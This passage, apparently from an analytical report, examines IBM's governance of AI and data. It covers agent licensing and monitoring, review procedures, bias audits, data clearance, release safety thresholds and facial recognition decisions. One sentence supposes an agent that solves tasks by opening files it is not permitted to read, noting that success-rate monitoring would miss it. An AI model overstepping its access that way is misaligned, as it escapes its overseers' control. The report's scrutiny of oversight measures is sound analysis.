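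The most concrete internal measures come from Lyteson's side of the company. Employees who want to build agents on IBM's systems need an "AI license to drive", which is also open to people outside the IT department. It certifies that they understand data privacy and security and can connect to company systems without causing outages, but it does not guarantee how a particular agent will behave.

Licensed employees build on a central platform that IBM has connected to its privacy and AI ethics reviews. Lyteson said the platform can set up a working environment in five or six minutes, whereas discussing the business case alone used to take two weeks. The platform also helps with the inventory problem, because IBM can see which agents are running on it, what data they use and what they cost. IBM still cannot see agents that employees build elsewhere.

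IBM monitors these agents after release. Lyteson gave the example of a support agent whose rate of solved problems falls from 82 to 75 percent, which would prompt an immediate investigation. This kind of measure works well for detecting an agent that has become less useful, but it would not necessarily detect one that solves problems by reading files it should not open.

In *The evolving ethics and governance landscape of agentic AI*, Boinodiris and Parker advise IBM's clients to restrict what an AI agent can do, require human approval and make sure that someone can interrupt it. In *The accountability gap in autonomous AI*, Slocum (2026) adds that companies should be able to show who authorised a transaction and whether the agent lost its access afterwards. These measures are more the work of security engineers than of privacy lawyers.

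IBM sells products for governing AI agents. In June 2025, it linked its governance and security software so that clients could audit agents and detect "shadow" agents that nobody had registered (IBM, 2025). In October 2026, it announced tools to discover agents, verify their identities, control their access and trace their actions (IBM, 2026). IBM did not say in either announcement whether the office uses the tools for its own programme.

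Vishal Chahal, who runs IBM's software laboratories in India, told Sharma in an interview in *Building Responsible AI at Scale* that even if a model hallucinates, an agent in IBM's Orchestrate product won't act unless the output complies with defined rules. Such rules are worth having, but they can block only the problems that the people writing them anticipated and were able to specify.

Cox wants agents to do some of the compliance work as well. In September 2025 Brown reported that an agentic "risk advisor" was coming to the IGP later that year, where it would make recommendations and act on the user's decisions. IBM does not appear to have announced its release, but if it is in use, the programme has to govern its own agent too.

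### First user and showcase

The office runs its compliance programme on software that IBM sells, and IBM uses the office to help sell it. IBM calls this practice "Client Zero". It goes back at least to IBM's GDPR readiness programme, which included a "Go-To-Market" team to create a product for clients (IBM, 2017). IBM later put its Personal Information Taxonomy into Cloud Pak for Data, a commercial data platform.

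The office itself has had commercial staff. According to a Meetup listing for a talk about the IGP, John Bowman joined the Chief Privacy Office in October 2022 as AI Ethics Market Strategy Lead, and his role included the "commercialisation of select IBM CPO assets". Parker, his fellow speaker, belonged to a Market Strategy team. Adding "Market Readiness" to Cox's title therefore made public a role that the office had already had for years.

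IBM defends the arrangement by saying that internal use improves its products. Mathur told Brown that her team began working with product developers because of what it learned from deploying their software across the company, and that it now helps plan new features. Cox also pointed to internal savings. The claim about products is plausible, because few clients could test governance software on thousands of systems at once, and IBM's privacy staff have a strong reason to complain about faults, since IBM may be fined if the software misses something. The Board's research has also reached clients through its Risk Atlas, a catalogue of AI risks that IBM built into watsonx.governance, its AI governance product.

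The conflict of interest is just as plain, because an office that helps to sell a product is less free to say that it does not work or to replace it with a competitor's. This conflict matters more now that the market has grown. Ashoori and Byrd (2026), in *IBM is a Leader in the Gartner® AI Governance Platforms Magic Quadrant™*, celebrated IBM's place in Gartner's first ranking of such software. Bain's *IBM Think 2026* (2026) reports that speakers at IBM's annual conference repeatedly cited $4.5 billion in productivity gains from the company's own use of its technology. That figure covers far more than governance, but it shows how much IBM's sales message depends on the technology working inside IBM.

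The conflict probably harms the public evidence more than the daily work. A privacy manager can report a fault to the developers in private and still praise the product in a case study. IBM's published figures measure speed, coverage and hours saved, but do not include any harmful system that PIMS caught or missed. A prospective buyer should treat the office as a vendor's reference customer and ask for examples of both.

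## How a proposed use of AI or data is reviewed

An IBM business unit that wants to use AI first reviews the ethics of its own proposal and passes hard cases to the Responsible Technology Board. The unit must also follow Ethics by Design, IBM's method for building ethical checks into AI and other algorithmic systems, and get clearance for any data it wants to use for training. IBM describes these checks in separate documents and does not appear to have published one procedure that connects them, so their order here is partly an inference.

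| Step | Who acts | Is it mandatory? | Can it stop a project? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | System owner | Probably | Not disclosed |
| Use-case assessment | Focal point in the business unit | Probably, at least where a use raises ethical concerns | Not disclosed, but the focal point can refer the case to the Board |
| Board review | Responsible Technology Board | For some uses | Yes |
| Ethics by Design questionnaire | System owner | Yes | Not disclosed |
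| Data clearance | Data reviewers | Yes, before training | It can keep a data set out of a model |
| Safety test | Model developers | For IBM's Granite language models | Yes, a low score holds the release |
| Monitoring | System owner, with software | Yes | Not disclosed |

### From registration to monitoring

The owner of a new system first enters it in PIMS, the platform that holds IBM's inventory. IBM said in 2023 that it was monitoring thousands of internal systems for compliance. It did not say whether anything prevents a team from launching an unregistered system.

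The next step is what IBM calls the Tech Ethics Use Case Assessment. A focal point considers what data went into the technology, where it will be used, who will use it, and whether someone could later put it to a second, harmful use. Suppose a client wants IBM to build a model that ranks job applicants. The focal point might find that the training data came from the client's past hiring decisions, which may have favoured men. Location matters because some cities, such as New York, regulate such tools. A trained recruiter may treat the rankings more cautiously than a busy manager. The client could later use the same model to choose which employees to dismiss.

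IBM then sets guardrails for the project. Montgomery told SecurityWeek that these could include limits on who may buy a product, contract terms and technical restrictions in the product. For the hiring model, IBM might require a recruiter to review every rejection. Contract terms are easy to add but work only if the client follows them.

Focal points settle low-risk cases themselves, but IBM does not publish the test that separates these from the cases the Board should see. If a focal point wrongly treats a project as low-risk, the ethical review may end without anyone outside the business unit looking at the project.

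It is also unclear how many projects go through the assessment. Kitty Chaney Reed, then a member of the Board, said in IBM's 2024 anniversary paper that the company assessed "every AI use case". In a shorter article for the same anniversary, IBM said the Board assessed individual uses that could raise ethical issues. Both statements can be true if focal points review every use case and the Board reviews only some, but IBM gives no figures for how many each reviews.

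Teams can present their proposals to the Board themselves. Jon Lester, who ran HR technology at IBM, did so several times before joining the Board in 2024. He said the Board's advice helped his team keep to the rule that "humans will continue to make decisions about humans". His account suggests that the Board often improves proposals instead of blocking them, but he was a new member quoted in an IBM article and was unlikely to criticize the process. John Thomas, a Board member whose teams install AI systems for clients, said the Board also oversees client work.

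According to IBM, the Board makes the results of its reviews available to all employees. This practice would be useful at any company because it lets staff see how reviewers treated similar cases before they design their own projects. Outsiders cannot see the results, so they have to rely on the few decisions IBM has chosen to discuss.

IBM does not say whether a system goes back to the focal point if monitoring after launch produces a bad result, or who has the authority to switch the system off.

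IBM has much less control over what its customers do. In answers collected in the *IBM Transparency Report*, IBM told the Stanford research centre CRFM that it had no access to data on outside use of its Granite models, even on its own watsonx.ai platform. To enforce its terms of use, it relies on methods such as self-reporting of high-risk activity and suspension after violations. Business customers have good reason to want this privacy, but it leaves IBM with few ways to check whether they comply with a guardrail.

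### Ethics by Design

IBM uses the use-case assessment to decide whether a project is acceptable and on what conditions, and Ethics by Design is the method for how the team builds it. A corporate directive establishes the method, and IBM requires system owners to follow it and to complete an evidence questionnaire. According to Green and Lim (2021), in *3 lessons from IBM on designing responsible, ethical AI*, the method was already compulsory for every business unit in 2021. IBM was then training all its employees in it.

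The accompanying playbook sets out which tools and measurements developers and data scientists should use, and what they should do about problems they find. One of the tools is AI Fairness 360, a free IBM toolkit for detecting and reducing bias. IBM calls the playbook's contents its "recommended methodology", so a team probably has to show that it dealt with fairness but may have some choice about how.

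The Chief Privacy Office, as the office was then called, was one of about ten groups that contributed to the Ethics by Design playbook. Others included the research, security, human resources and legal departments. Montgomery and Rossi were accountable for the playbook's development as co-chairs of the Board, which also sponsors the method.

Besides the model owner, who is accountable for the system, IBM's 2023 case study gives two people distinct duties:

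- The lawyer evaluates the product's legal compliance and any ethical concerns, and can help explain what IBM has done about them.
- The data scientist examines the data for ethical concerns from selection through deployment, and must know how and why the team built the model and what its results mean.

This division puts a named person in charge but leaves much of the checking to people with a stake in the project. The owner wants the system to launch, and the data scientist may be examining their own work. The lawyer must look for problems and may later have to defend the company's response to them. IBM does not say who verifies the questionnaire answers or what happens when the evidence is weak. A company that adopts this method should have someone outside the project check at least a sample of the answers.

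### IBM's own hiring tools

The most detailed public example of the process is IBM's response to New York City's Local Law 144. The law covers automated tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment in hiring and promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool in advance.

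The owner of an HR system at IBM had to meet several other sets of requirements. Some came from the company's own directives on Ethics by Design and Privacy by Design, which builds data protection into a system from the start. Others came from two outside frameworks that IBM wanted to follow. One was the safeguards against bias in workforce software from the Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies. The other was the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency.

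With support from the Board, the Chief Privacy Office built a single workflow that covered all of these. One description of the training data, for instance, could help with the privacy review, the ethics questionnaire and preparation for the bias audit. The workflow is one of the few parts of the review where IBM clearly identifies the office's own contribution.

The audit itself centres on a number called the impact ratio. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor first calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants who get through. The auditor then divides that rate by the rate of the most successful group:

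impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ highest selection rate of any group

Suppose 200 women and 200 men apply for jobs, and the tool selects 60 of the women and 80 of the men. The selection rate is 30 percent for women and 40 percent for men, so the women's impact ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75.

Local Law 144 does not set a passing ratio. American employment regulators have long used four-fifths, or 0.8, as a rough warning sign, and the invented tool's ratio is below that. If the tool had selected four more women, the ratio would have been 0.8. The ratio doesn't show what caused the gap, which could be a biased model or a real difference in relevant experience. An auditor's figure is therefore a reason to investigate, but it can't establish whether the tool is fair.

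IBM says its software can run internal tests for disparate impact, which would help an owner find a low impact ratio before the auditor does. In its account, IBM describes the workflow but does not give impact ratios for its hiring tools, mention the independent audit, or say whether the process led it to change or withdraw a tool.

### Data clearance

An acceptable project can still depend on data that IBM has no right to use. Data clearance deals with this risk before training begins, since it is much easier to leave data out than to remove its influence from a finished model.

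IBM does not publish its full criteria, but its work on Granite shows some of them. According to Stanford CRFM, the developers remove code without a permissive licence because it would fail clearance. They also exclude a list of web addresses known for pirated or harmful content. IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI* adds that the developers tag each document with its licence status and other details, in a system connected to the company-wide data governance review. They gathered about 10 petabytes of data, used only a small part of it, and kept records of most of what they discarded. Those records could help IBM answer a copyright owner who asks whether a particular work was used to train a model.

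IBM estimates that the time needed to process a clearance request fell over eight months from early 2024, by 58 percent for third-party data and 62 percent for its own data. It does not give the original processing times, so the time saved cannot be calculated from these percentages.

IBM credits part of the improvement to "enhanced data provenance standards" but does not say whose. They are very probably the Data Provenance Standards published in 2024 by the Data & Trust Alliance, of which IBM is a member. These standards provide a common way to describe a data set, including its origin and permitted uses. If a supplier provides this information at the start, the reviewer does not have to look for it.

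The standards may not account for all of the gains. IBM says only that they "helped contribute" to them, and it also combined its separate routes for bringing in data. IBM also doesn't say how many requests reviewers refused before and after the change. Better records can make a review both faster and more careful, but a review could also be faster because reviewers check less carefully.

IBM says at the top of its case study that it has approved more than 2,000 data sets and models for potential reuse, but further down it gives the figure as more than 1,000. One number may be newer. Both figures count approvals, so they do not show how often anyone reused the material.

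### The transparency index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), an outside assessment, gave 13 companies one point for each of 100 indicators on which their disclosure was satisfactory. IBM received 95 points for its disclosures about Granite, against an average of about 41, and met six indicators that no other company met. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), this was the highest score in the index's three editions.

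The score is good evidence that IBM keeps records and is willing to publish them, since it could hardly have described its sources, filtering and training costs in such detail otherwise. But the index measures disclosure, not whether the company made good decisions. IBM earned one point by explaining that it could not share details of government contracts without the customers' consent, and another by saying that it had no way to detect text generated by Granite. Wan and colleagues also found that scores depended considerably on the effort companies put into their reports.

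IBM lost five points. The one most relevant to governance was for refusing to publish statistics on how it enforces its terms of use. IBM also failed to disclose how much Granite's training data overlapped with the tests of Granite's abilities, and said it had not measured this overlap for Granite 3.

IBM's answers give one definite threshold for blocking a model's release. According to Stanford CRFM, a model must score at least 0.8 on AttaQ, an IBM test that uses hostile questions to provoke harmful responses. If it scores lower, IBM holds the release until the developers improve the model's safety. The score is an average over seven categories, including violence, discrimination and leaks of personal information. One version of Granite 3.0 averaged about 0.85, and its lowest category score was 0.81, for personal information.

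Because the threshold applies to the average score, a model could pass despite a serious weakness in one category. For example, a model that scored 0.9 in six categories and 0.3 on personal information would average 0.81 and pass. A minimum score for each category would prevent this, and a privacy office would have good reason to ask for one. IBM does not say whether its office helped set the threshold.

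The Board also reviews Granite models before release, but IBM describes its role as providing "feedback and development considerations", which is weaker than a power to approve or refuse. For these models, the safety score seems to be a stricter check than the ethics review.

In the same answers, IBM cites a job-matching engine that a client, Blue Pearl, built on Granite as evidence of the model's benefits. But under IBM's terms, Granite is not intended for uses that the European Union's AI Act classes as high-risk, which generally include recruitment software. The client may operate outside Europe, or its engine may fall outside the legal definition. A focal point reviewing secondary uses should still question this kind of use, and IBM does not say whether one did.

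IBM gave the audit firm Schellman more access to Granite's training data than the public has, as part of certification under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The certification supports IBM's claim that it has a working system of controls, but it does not cover whether the Board was right about a particular project.

### Facial recognition

Reuters' *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021) provides the best public evidence of the Board stopping a project. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a client asked IBM to adapt facial recognition technology to spot people with fevers or face coverings. The Board, then about 20 department leaders, declined. Montgomery said the Board had concluded that manual checks would be enough and would intrude less on privacy, because nobody would keep the photographs for an AI database.

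Good privacy reviewers ask whether a less intrusive method would work, as the Board did here. The case also shows that the Board could turn away a paying client. IBM later gave up its general-purpose facial recognition products. However, the account of the Board's reasons comes from its own co-chair, and one refusal is little evidence of how often the Board rejects proposals.

Google gave Reuters more detail about one of its own refusals. A committee in its cloud business voted unanimously against helping a financial firm assess people's creditworthiness, because the system might repeat past discrimination. The committee then ruled out all similar deals until it could resolve the problem. A general rule like this saves staff from arguing the same case again and makes it harder for a more valuable client to get a different answer.

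Critics quoted by Reuters doubted that any company's internal committee could be truly independent. Jascha Galaski of the Civil Liberties Union for Europe preferred external oversight and thought it unrealistic to expect company committees to become transparent and independent.

The main outside study of IBM's process does not resolve these doubts. The World Economic Forum published it in September 2021 with the Markkula Center, an ethics institute at Santa Clara University. According to the Forum's *Responsible Use of Technology* (2021), the study was meant to present IBM's experience so that other organisations could adopt similar practices. It was not an audit, and Green and Lim note that IBM takes part in many of the Forum's AI projects.

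In *Responsible Use of Technology*, a summary of the study, Ganapini (2021) cites IBM's rethinking of facial recognition as a sign of its commitment to ethical design. Even the friendly outside accounts rely heavily on this same case. Ganapini also argues that companies need independent oversight to be fully trustworthy, and discloses that she was working with Rossi's research team at the time.

In 2023, The Verge and Liberty Investigates, a British journalism group, reported that IBM had signed a $69.8 million contract with the UK Home Office for a biometrics platform that would provide facial recognition to police and immigration officials. Critics saw this as a breach of IBM's promise to leave the facial recognition field.

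IBM replied that it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition and did not support its use for mass surveillance or racial profiling. It said the Home Office system would help identify suspects by comparing them with stored fingerprints and photographs, and could not accept video, which is normally needed to scan a crowd.

The reply is consistent with the wording of IBM's commitment, which covered general-purpose products, but is harder to reconcile with Montgomery's simpler statement to SecurityWeek that "in some cases, such as facial recognition, we simply won't sell it". Matching a suspect's photograph against a police database is less intrusive than scanning a crowd, but a false match can still lead the police to the wrong person. IBM does not appear to have said whether the Board or the office reviewed the contract, so it is unclear whether they approved this use or never considered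 it.
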